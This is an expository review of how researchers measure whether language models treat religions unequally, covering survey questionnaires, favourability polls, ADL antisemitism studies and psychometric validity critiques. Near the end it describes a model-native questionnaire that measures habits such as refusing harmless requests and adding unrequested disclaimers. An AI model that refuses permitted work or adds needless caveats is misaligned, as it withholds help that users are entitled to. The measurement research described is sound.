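# Measuring whether language models treat religions unequally, with the methods of survey research

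## Surveys of religious attitudes and language models: the background

Religious bias in language models is a systematic difference in how models describe, judge or serve people of different religions, or in how they treat the religions themselves. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to requests; OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Research on this bias draws on two older kinds of work. Computer scientists have searched the output of such programs for slurs and stereotypes, and survey researchers have spent decades asking people how they feel about Catholics, Muslims or atheists. Findings on models conflict, partly because researchers have defined bias differently and used different instruments to look for it.

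### How a model produces a reply

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the use of psychological tests on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this as P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

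Language models are trained in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model processes internet-scale text from books, articles and websites, and predicts the next token at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Nobody labels passages as fair or unfair. The resulting base model continues a passage much as its sources would, including in how it writes about religions. *Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) notes more generally that models often carry over the biases of uncurated internet text, to the detriment of vulnerable groups.

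In post-training, the next phase, developers train the base model further on a smaller set of examples that people have annotated, or on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and stays closer to human values. Most models that the public uses have gone through both phases. Carty, Fulda and Reade (2026), in *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied*, recall that it was once fairly easy to get toxic statements about religion out of a model, and that later improvements dealt with many such problems. They argue that because use has grown exponentially in the meantime, the small and implicit biases that remain have a larger total effect. The improvements also make bias harder to measure, because post-training can give a model careful, courteous answers to direct questions about Muslims or Mormons while leaving its other habits, such as which holidays appear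 in the stories it writes, largely unchanged.

A language model can give different replies to the same request because it only computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then has to pick one. The software can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding), which gives the same text every time, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

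The decoding method can change the result of a comparison between religions. Suppose a tester asks for a rating of warmth toward Sikhs from 1 to 5, and the model gives probability 0.6 to the answer 4, 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 5. For Buddhists it gives 0.6 to 4, 0.1 to 3 and 0.3 to 5. Greedy decoding returns a 4 both times, so the tester records no difference. Sampling at temperature 1 gives averages of 3.8 and 4.2 over many draws, a gap of 0.4 points. At temperature 0.5 the gap shrinks to about 0.35, though the model is the same. A tester who samples a single reply for each religion could find a gap in either direction, or none.

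A model's answer depends on the preceding text as well as on the random draw. Rewording a question, adding an earlier turn to the conversation, or telling the model to answer as a particular person changes the input and therefore the probabilities. Companies often place their own instructions before the user's request, and the user does not usually see them. Ye and colleagues also warn of data contamination. If the questionnaire was in the training text, the model may reproduce what it has memorised.

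### How surveys measure attitudes to religious groups

Nobody can observe warmth toward Hindus directly. Psychologists call it a construct, an abstract attribute that helps to explain and predict behaviour, and they measure it through items, which are single questions or statements that draw an observable answer. A scale here is a set of items whose answers the researcher combines into one score. For language models, Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in the replies and make no claim about a feeling behind them. This is also the safest way to read "attitude" when the word describes a model.

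A score is reliable if, when nothing relevant has changed, it stays much the same on another day, with another rater, or with another item for the same construct. Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, X = T + E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. The average of several items is more reliable than a single item because their errors partly cancel. If a single item has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four comparable items has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

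Validity is the degree to which a score captures the construct it is supposed to capture. A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, for instance politeness where the researcher wanted warmth. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores predict the outcomes they should, as when an aptitude test forecasts job performance, and whether they relate to other measures as expected from theory. For religious attitudes, an obvious check is whether people who state warmth toward a group also treat its members well.

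Surveys often ask about religious groups with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each group from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. American election surveys have used it since the 1960s. The ratings are less exact than they look, because two people who feel the same way about a group may rate it 70 and 55. Some respondents give high numbers to every group, a habit survey researchers call a response style. Favourability questions instead offer a few labelled answers, from "very favourable" to "very unfavourable".

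In a survey published in March 2023, the Pew Research Center asked American adults how favourably they viewed various religious groups. Jews were viewed favourably by 35% and unfavourably by 6%. For Muslims the figures were 17% and 22%, and for Mormons 15% and 25%. About six in ten respondents leaned neither way on each of these groups, since they could also answer "neither" or say that they did not know enough. Evangelical Christians were rated favourably by 28% and unfavourably by 27%, but among people who were not evangelicals themselves the figures were 18% and 32%. Members of a large group raise its overall rating, and an analyst can correct for that by excluding them. A model belongs to no religion, so this correction does not apply to it. Models can, however, decline to rate a group, which is comparable to a neutral answer, and a tester who discards those replies may lose part of the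 difference between religions. Any such comparison also assumes that the question means the same thing whichever group it names, a property known as measurement invariance.

### Three meanings of unequal treatment

Pew's question records what people say about a group. A tester can at least put the same question to a model, asking it to rate each religion and comparing the ratings. Unequal treatment in this sense is a difference in the attitudes the model states. The method costs little, and its results are easy to set beside decades of human surveys.

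A model can also treat users or other people differently according to their faith, regardless of the ratings it gives. Joshua Tom of Seattle Pacific University and co-authors asked models to write sermons and varied the race and religious tradition of the clergyperson. According to CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a notice from a population research centre at the University of Washington, the sermons for evangelical pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams. It is unclear whether this counts as worse treatment, since a rabbi may want a denser text and real sermons may differ in the same direction. Advice on conversion is a clearer example. In the research behind Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), every model steered users in a repeatable pattern, toward Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and away from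 Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions a faith at all. Researchers quoted in OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* observed that earlier work on bias mostly looked for the presence of something, such as a slur. That kind of test misses omissions. Axios reports that Americans expected religion to come up in 45% to 59% of answers to moral and life questions, depending on the topic, while models brought it up in 5% to 16%. These figures describe an inequality between religious and secular approaches to life. To find out whether there is also an inequality between religions, a tester has to count mentions of each faith separately and compare them with some fair share. The expectations are also those of Americans, and people elsewhere may expect more or less religion in an answer.

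A model may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it could rate every religion at 70 but write a clumsier funeral speech for a Hindu family than for a Methodist one, and leave religion out whenever someone asks how to cope with a death.

### Why religion is harder to test than race or sex

The standard test for racial bias is to send two requests that are identical except for one detail, such as the name on a job application, and to treat any consistent difference in the responses as bias. This works only if the detail is irrelevant to how the request should be answered. Race nearly always is. Sex is irrelevant slightly less often, since some medical questions need different answers for men and women. Religion often changes what a good reply would be.

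Christians hold that Jesus was the son of God, Muslims hold that he was a prophet and not divine, and atheists reject the premise that God exists, so no reply can consistently affirm all three positions. Declining to endorse a doctrine is not in itself an insult to its believers, but a bias score can easily combine items that ask for agreement with a doctrine and items that ask for warmth toward its believers.

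Religions also set rules, so a Muslim and a Jewish user who ask what they may serve at a wedding should get different answers. The rules differ within a religion too. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues tested models on Islamic rulings sorted by the four major Sunni schools of law, because an answer that is right for a follower of one school may be wrong for a follower of another. A tester who treats Islam as a single category is choosing one group's version of it, often without noticing.

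Religions also differ in their attitudes to conversion. Jehovah's Witnesses go door to door to find converts, Judaism accepts converts but does not seek them, and the Druze, a religious community of the Middle East, accept none. A model that encouraged someone drawn to the Witnesses but replied cautiously to someone drawn to Judaism might be accurately describing each religion's attitude to converts. This defence does not fit well with the steering that Axios reported, in which models leaned away from the Witnesses, who recruit more actively than almost anyone, and toward Sikhism, which mostly does not recruit.

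### How much people ask about religion, and how little research there is

These difficulties matter more because many people ask chatbots about religion. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT alone received about 70 million requests about religion a week between September 2025 and September 2026. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) reports that 45% of them concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Requests about Muslim topics increased at Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christian topics increased at Easter. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, another 16 million about understanding practices and holidays, and a similar number about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity concerned Bible passages.

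Most of this is people asking for help, and hardly any of it resembles a request to rate Muslims from 0 to 100. This suggests that a difference in the quality of help would affect far more users than a difference in stated warmth.

The figures are for requests, not believers. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some may come from people learning about a faith other than their own. The five shares also add up to only 86%, which leaves nearly ten million requests a week under other headings. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of minority faiths in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, published by the Pagan news outlet The Wild Hunt. Auditors face the same problem, since they cannot detect that a religion is badly served if the sorting scheme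 does not recognise it.

Research on religious bias has not kept pace with the use of language models. Carty and colleagues reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models and concluded that religion had been studied far less than other targets of bias. FaithInvest, a non-profit that works with religious groups on their investments, reports that 0.2% of papers address religious bias, which would be roughly two dozen of 12,000. The figure is this low probably because the rule for which papers count is strict. Four collections of test material listed in *Religious Bias Landscape*, all from 2020 and 2021, cover religion among other biases (CrowS-Pairs, RedditBias, StereoSet and BOLD), and many later papers have used them. But a few dozen questions about religion in a general test are not a study of religious bias, so it seems safe to conclude that the subject is neglected.

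Researchers disagree about how to measure whether language models treat religions unequally, and they hold four broad views. Some give models survey questionnaires much as they would give them to people, because they think the answers form stable patterns that can be compared across religions. Critics of that approach argue that a questionnaire written for people does not measure anything comparable in a program, whose answers may shift with the wording or the order of the options. Others test what models do rather than what attitudes they state, by sending requests that differ only in the faith of the person concerned and comparing the replies. A fourth group thinks the main inequality lies in what models leave out, and that researchers should count how often models mention religion in general, and each religion in particular, where people would expect them to.

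## The case for surveying models as if they were people

Pollsters have decades of practice asking about religious groups, and a tester who wants to know how a language model rates Muslims or Mormons can borrow their questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out the advantages in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Experts choose a good poll's topics and word its questions to avoid ambiguity. Each question comes with answers from real people and details such as their age, party and religion. The questions are multiple-choice, so a program can score a model's answers. Using public questions also helps because a tester who writes new ones may, knowingly or not, write ones that produce the expected bias. Anyone can put the Pew Research Center's questions to the same model and check the result.

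Supporters of this approach can use it without believing that a model holds opinions. Santurkar and colleagues use the word "opinions" for brevity, and they treat the answers as reflecting the people who shaped the model, from the writers of its training text to the workers who rated its replies. The approach requires the answers to form a stable pattern, and critics suspect that many are artefacts of the question format. One reply is that different questionnaires often give similar results. Ye and colleagues list several studies that found a left-libertarian lean in widely used models. Some used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, and others used questionnaires that help voters choose a party.

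Surveying a model is also cheap. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), researchers paid American adults $2.25 each to rate their agreement with 64 statements, or about $850 for the 376 people whose answers they kept. A model can rate the same statements in minutes, and a tester can repeat the survey whenever a company releases a new version. The researchers adapted their statements from Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had already given to models, so both people and models have now answered versions of the same questions.

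### From a poll question to a score

A tester who wants to know how a model rates Mormons first chooses the questions, before seeing any replies. Preferably, a large human sample has already answered them, as with Pew's favourability question.

The tester then writes out the question with lettered answers and tells the model to reply with one letter. Most models will choose an answer in this format, whereas post-trained models often respond to an open-ended question with a polite paragraph that gives no rating. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1% to 2% on multiple-choice questions, even among models whose developers had encouraged them not to take sides on contentious issues.

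The tester also has to make clear whose answer they want. A bare question gets the model's default answer. A tester can instead tell the model to answer as a Democrat or a Catholic would, or ask it to estimate what the public thinks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), for example, compared real polls with models' estimates of how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024. Only the default answer is evidence of the model's own stated attitude. If a model correctly reports that many Americans dislike atheists, the tester cannot count that as bias against atheists, because it shows only what the model knows about Americans.

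A tester learns little from a single reply, because the software may have drawn it at random. If the company discloses the model's next-token probabilities, the tester can read them directly. Suppose the model gives 0.12 to A ("very favourable"), 0.48 to B ("somewhat favourable"), 0.18 to C ("somewhat unfavourable"), 0.02 to D ("very unfavourable") and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens. Dividing each of the four answer probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives a distribution of 0.15, 0.60, 0.225 and 0.025. If the company does not disclose the probabilities, the tester can ask the question many times and count the letters. With a hundred replies, a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

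The last step is to compare the model with people. Pollsters weight respondents so that the sample resembles the population, and the weighted shares form the human distribution, say 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same four answers. Santurkar and colleagues compare the two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one into the other, measured as the probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. In this example the distance is 0.275 steps. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.275/3, or about 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The tester averages this score over all the questions.

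Measuring in steps accounts for the order of the answers. If every person answered "very favourable", a model that always answered "somewhat favourable" would score 0.67 and one that always answered "very unfavourable" would score 0. A measure that ignored the order would give both models the same score. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance, because a refusal has no place on the scale, and compare refusal rates separately.

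To find out whether a model rates religions unequally, the tester has to repeat the procedure with each religion's name in the question and compare the distributions of answers with one another. The best-known survey studies of models left this out because they measured whose opinions the models' answers matched.

### Whose religious opinions models share

The procedure took its present form in 2023, when Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls, and gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. All 60 groups answered more like the general public than any of the models did. The newest OpenAI model tested typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas even people of the same party would have disagreed.

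Base models, which had only been pre-trained, came closest to the opinions of Protestants, Roman Catholics, people with lower incomes and political moderates. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to the non-religious and to members of religions other than Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism. All nine models were a poor match for Mormons and for people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with other prompt templates and with the answer options in a different order.

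These findings describe agreement across many topics, including guns, privacy and health. A model whose answers are far from those of Mormons on average may simply give more liberal answers than most Mormons do, and may still rate Mormons quite warmly.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method to international surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

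One of their examples involves a religious stereotype that only a human sample could have exposed. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% call it acceptable. When the researchers asked the model how someone from Russia would answer the same question, it put 74% of its probability on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable", and in a written answer it gave Orthodox Christian morality as one of the reasons. Anyone without the Russian figures might have found this answer plausible.

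### Agreement with statements about Jews

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has applied the method to a single religious group. For ADL's *Generating Hate* (March 2025), researchers asked GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Llama (Meta) whether they strongly agreed, somewhat agreed, somewhat disagreed or strongly disagreed with 86 statements, such as the claim that Jewish business people favour other Jews when hiring. Each model received 8,600 queries, 100 for each statement. According to ADL's press release, *Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias Found in Leading AI Models* (2025), the partner in the project was Builders for Tomorrow, an organisation that opposes anti-Jewish and anti-Western ideologies.

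The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 4, with 4 the least biased, and reversed the scale for statements where agreement was the unbiased answer. Anything short of the strongest rejection of a biased statement therefore lowers the score. A model that rejected a slur "somewhat" half the time and "strongly" the other half would average 3.5. On the Holocaust, where many statements tested factual knowledge, most models averaged 3.8 or 3.9, while Llama averaged 3.3.

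Some of the statements concerned conspiracy theories unrelated to Jews, which served as a benchmark. Every model except GPT did worse on the theories about Jews. One pair of statements differed only in whether the US government or "the Jews" had been behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. All four models rejected the claim about the government, but every model except GPT scored noticeably worse on the claim about Jews. This is good evidence that those three models handled antisemitic theories less firmly than other theories. The benchmark includes no other religion, however, so the study cannot show whether the models treated Jews worse than Muslims or Hindus.

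Other choices also affected the scores. The average was 3.57 when the user gave no name and 3.4 when the request opened with a name such as Tova, Abed or Emily. Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time, compared with 1% for Gemini, and the averages exclude these replies. The prompt asked for "the most likely answer" to each question, which a model could take as a request to predict what people would choose.

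In Jewish Insider's *Leading AI tools demonstrate 'concerning' bias against Israel and Jews* (2025), Meta objected that people usually ask AI tools open-ended questions and do not make them pick from a list, and that the study had used an older model. Google pointed out that the researchers had tested the developer version of Gemini, not the consumer product. Supporters of surveys can reply to Meta that polls of people don't resemble ordinary conversation either, and are still useful. But this reply works only if a model's poll answers carry over to other settings, which Santurkar and colleagues left as an open question.

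A later ADL study offers some evidence on this. For the organisation's AI Index, released in January 2026, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. The chats included survey questions, open-ended prompts, conversations with several steps, and requests to summarise documents or interpret images. Human and AI evaluators judged how well each model recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist content. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that, on average, the models did best on the survey questions and worst on the summaries. Some summaries included arguments for the claim that Jews control the financial system, with no counterargument. Meta was right that the format matters, but in this case the survey questions made the models look better than they did in other tasks.

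The index gave Claude 80 points out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and xAI's Grok 21, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL rates Anthropic’s Claude best AI model at detecting antisemitism* (2026). A year earlier, ADL had found Claude and GPT the most biased against Israel, but in the index Claude was especially good at countering anti-Zionist claims. Newer models may explain the change. The two studies also scored different things, and a model can disagree with a slur when asked but fail to notice it in a document.

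Rating questions can also reveal bias in text that a model writes, without asking about the group. Jeffay (2026), in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*, describes an experiment by the Israeli researchers Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead. They had ChatGPT invent 126 typically Jewish names and 126 others, and write a 100-word biography for each. They then removed the names and every reference to religion, and asked a different model to rate the characters. The second model rated the originally Jewish characters as more competent, privileged and dominant, and as less warm and likeable. People in the United States rated the same characters in much the same way. This is encouraging for the survey approach, because a model and a human sample gave similar answers to similar questions about the same material.

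### Attitudes toward several religions at once

Few studies have used surveys to compare religions with one another. Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, asked five models how members of one American religious group feel about another, for example whether Catholics like Mormons. They covered atheists, Catholics, evangelicals, Jews, mainline Protestants and Mormons, and also asked how each of these groups feels about Muslims, which makes 36 pairs. They used twelve wordings, half yes-or-no and half open, and put each to the model three times. The models answered freely, and a program rated each reply from −1 to +1 by the emotional tone of its words.

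The researchers compared the models' scores with the Pew favourability survey published in March 2023, which had 10,588 respondents. For each pair of groups, they subtracted the unfavourable share from the favourable share, then calculated how closely these figures tracked the models' scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated. With the two kinds of question mixed, the correlation was 0.47 for GPT-3.5, 0.41 for both versions of Meta's Llama 2, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for Vicuna, a small open model.

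Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the models' output aligns well with real surveys, which seems generous for religion. A correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation between pairs, and with only 36 pairs, the results for GPT-4 and Vicuna could easily be chance. GPT-4, the most advanced of the five models, did best on feelings between nationalities, with a correlation of 0.62, so its weak result is specific to religion. It may have learned in post-training to describe all relations between faiths in similar, polite terms, which would leave little variation to compare with the poll.

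Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, gave models two questionnaires. The first was Pew's religious typology, 16 questions that sort Americans by belief and practice. Six models came out as highly religious, five as somewhat religious and three as non-religious, though Liu and colleagues had expected them to be secular. Some of these placements are hard to take literally, because the questions include how often the respondent attends religious services. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can answer this only hypothetically.

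The second questionnaire, which they took from the code-sharing site GitHub, has 133 statements with five degrees of agreement. It gives each of several religions a score from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and a lower score is more favourable. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for four of the models.

| Model | Catholic | Protestant | Jewish | Muslim | Buddhist | Hindu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
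| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.1 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 26.2 |
| Phi 3 | 38.2 | 24.6 | 18.7 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 14.1 |
| ChatGLM 2 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 36.5 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |

GPT-4 Turbo was almost neutral toward Catholicism and clearly favourable toward Hinduism, Judaism and Islam. ChatGLM 2, a Chinese model, was about 30 points more favourable toward Hinduism than toward Islam. These gaps are large and differ between models, so they cannot all come from the questionnaire. But the questionnaire uses different statements for each religion, so the scores are comparable only if those statements are equally easy to agree with. Vicuna's scores, all close to 50, may reflect a tendency to choose the same answer more than an even-handed view of religion.

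### What a gap would show if the method is sound

If these problems are solved, so that a question means the same for every religion and rewording it doesn't change the answers, a tester can put Pew's question to a model many times for each group and subtract the unfavourable share from the favourable one. Among Americans the result is +29 for Jews, −5 for Muslims and −10 for Mormons. If a model scored +60, +58 and +20 for the same groups, its answers would be 40 points less favourable to Mormons than to Jews, close to the 39-point gap among Americans. The gap between Jews and Muslims would be only 2 points, compared with 34 among Americans.

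One explanation for such a result would be that the model learned both gaps from its training text, and post-training then removed the one people complain about most. A developer could test this by asking the base model the same question, and could check the next version in the same way.

The human figures are a reference point and need not be a target. Santurkar and colleagues describe their measures as a probe and warn developers against optimising for them, since a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also match the public's prejudices. A tester who wants equal ratings would compare the gap in the model's ratings with zero, while one checking whether the model exaggerates existing prejudice would compare it with the gap in the poll.

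How much such a gap matters in practice depends on whether it predicts what a model does in other tasks. Liu and colleagues tested this by having six of their models detect hate speech against different religious groups. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. The four models that Pew's typology had placed in religious categories scored between 71 and 75. The two it had placed among the "Religion Resisters" scored 56 and 9. Liu and colleagues read this as a link between religiosity and detection, but the sample is tiny, and the two Religion Resisters differ from each other by far more than the two religious categories do.

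The scores for individual religions fit the idea even less well. LongChat's questionnaire answers were most favourable toward Buddhism and least favourable toward Judaism, yet it was best at detecting hate speech against Jews and worst at detecting it against Buddhists. The four better detectors all did best on posts about Jews and Muslims, probably because the test material contains more such posts. That leaves very little direct evidence that a model which rates a religion unfavourably also serves its members badly.

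## The case that questionnaires written for people do not measure models

Critics of the survey approach argue that a model's rating of a religion does not measure an attitude, and so might not predict how the model serves that religion's members. Their reasons are that models' answers do not vary together in the way people's answers do, and that the attitudes models state often do not match their behaviour in other tasks. Most of the research behind both claims concerns personality tests, and only a little of it concerns religion.

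### What gives a questionnaire score its meaning

Psychologists who build a questionnaire start with a theory of a trait, such as extraversion, and write items that should reflect it. They give the items to a sample of the people they want to study, check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, drop the items that don't fit and try again. The result is a measurement model. In its simplest form, a person's answer to item i is

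X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, α_i is the item's baseline and ε_i is noise. The loading, λ_i, is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. A questionnaire's factor structure is the pattern of which items rise and fall together. Researchers use it to infer how many traits the questionnaire measures and which items belong to each.

The values of α and λ come from a particular population, and a score keeps its meaning in a new group only if the same values hold there. Two respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. This condition is called measurement invariance, and psychologists test for it before comparing groups such as speakers of two languages. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*,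 objected that researchers were giving personality tests to models without such a check. The objection also applies to polls about religious groups. If α and λ are different for a model, a tester cannot compare the model's rating of Mormons with the rating American adults give.

### A personality test on three models

Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, beginning with a 50-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits for which they had answers from about a million people. Some items are forward-keyed, such as "I am extraverted", and others are reverse-keyed, such as "I am introverted". After researchers flip the scores on the reverse-keyed items, a consistent respondent should score about the same on both sets. Someone who strongly agrees with everything would score 5 on the forward-keyed items and 1 on the reverse-keyed items.

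Among people, the average difference between the two sets was close to zero. GPT-4's difference was 0.6 points, larger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but could be chance. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which often agreed with an item and its opposite, had a difference of 1.5 points. Fewer than one person in 200 had a difference that large. Shifting every answer 0.75 points toward "agree" would produce it.

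For the second experiment they used a newer inventory with 60 items. A model gives almost the same answers each time it takes the inventory, which leaves no variation to analyse, so they told the models to answer as 100 invented characters, described by details such as a love of hiking. People's answers to this inventory fall into five clear blocks, one for each personality trait. None of the models' answers did, although GPT-4's showed traces of the pattern.

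The table gives their results when each model could see its earlier answers. Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from how closely the items on a scale vary together, and a value of at least 0.7 is usually considered acceptable. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how well a proposed factor structure reproduces the answers, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait |
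|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people did, but its answers fit the assumed structure very poorly. Alpha rises when items vary together for any reason, and it is meaningful only if the assumed structure is right. So even if a model answers ten items about Buddhists very consistently, that does not show that the items measure warmth toward Buddhists.

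The evidence is weaker against GPT-4 than against the other two models. GPT-4's answers fitted the simple structure about as well as people's did, and fitted worse only on the more detailed one. The variation came from invented characters, so the experiment partly tested how well the models played roles. Sühr and colleagues note that results may differ for other models, and all three of theirs date from 2023.

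### The call for tests made for AI

Three years later, several of the same researchers made this a general argument. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests for AI instead. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean the robot had died.

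They identify two problems. First, a model does not belong to the population that supplied the loadings, so the loadings may not apply to it. Second, the trait itself may not suit a model, because psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people, who have bodies and social lives.

Their worked example is an item on whether the respondent is inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in the answers. When they gave the inventory to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The comparison is not entirely fair to GPT-4, because the human figure describes differences between people and the other describes differences between random draws from one program. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied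 its answer to them.

Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is open to dispute, and list this among the problems researchers must solve before they can build sound tests. Another is what counts as a representative sample of models, since thousands derive from a few originals. Researchers do have one advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training or the order of the answer options and observe the effect directly.

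The position paper also warns against taking human-like averages as proof that a test works. People's average Big Five scores lie roughly between 2.9 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. A program that answered 4 to every item would average 3, within the human range, if half the items were reverse-keyed. Vicuna's near-neutral scores for every religion may have arisen the same way.

### Current models as stand-ins for survey respondents

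Newer models might answer questionnaires more like people do. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and job role, and told it to answer as each person. Testers do much the same when they tell a model to answer as a Catholic.

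The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the human data, including the spread of answers and the correlations between items. The best model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how often people chose each answer and how their answers were correlated, scored 0.82. The copula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the answers of the other 163 employees, while the models saw no one's answers.

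A simple classifier could tell each model's simulated employees from the real ones almost perfectly. A simulated employee's answers also varied less from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The models' answers contained statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data had none.

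The models did much better on differences between groups. When the researchers changed a profile from manager to non-manager or the reverse, the answers moved in the right direction by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real average difference of 0.46 between the two groups. So a model told to answer as a Catholic may reproduce the average difference between Catholics and other people, but a tester should not rely on it to show how much Catholics disagree or how their attitudes are related. These results don't measure a model's own stated attitudes, because every model was answering as someone else.

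### Whether stated attitudes predict behaviour

Even a questionnaire with a sound factor structure is of little use to an auditor if its scores are unrelated to what the model does. Earlier studies found such a gap using human personality tests, possibly because human traits don't describe models well. Contreras (2026) removed this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by using a questionnaire written for models. Its 300 items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times.

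Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits, which stayed nearly the same when Contreras split the data in half. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each. To compare the answers with behaviour, Contreras sent every model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated all the replies on the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

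| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judge models agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.51, so there were real differences between the models to detect. But the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The result for guardedness is the most striking, because people rated that trait most reliably. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, but even there self-reports hardly predicted how many words a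 model wrote.

With 25 models and 20 requests, the estimate for any single trait is rough. Contreras also found that agree-or-disagree items and scenario items ranked the models in unrelated orders, even when both targeted the same habit. Part of the gap may therefore come from question format, and a tester cannot assume that a model would describe itself the same way in another format.

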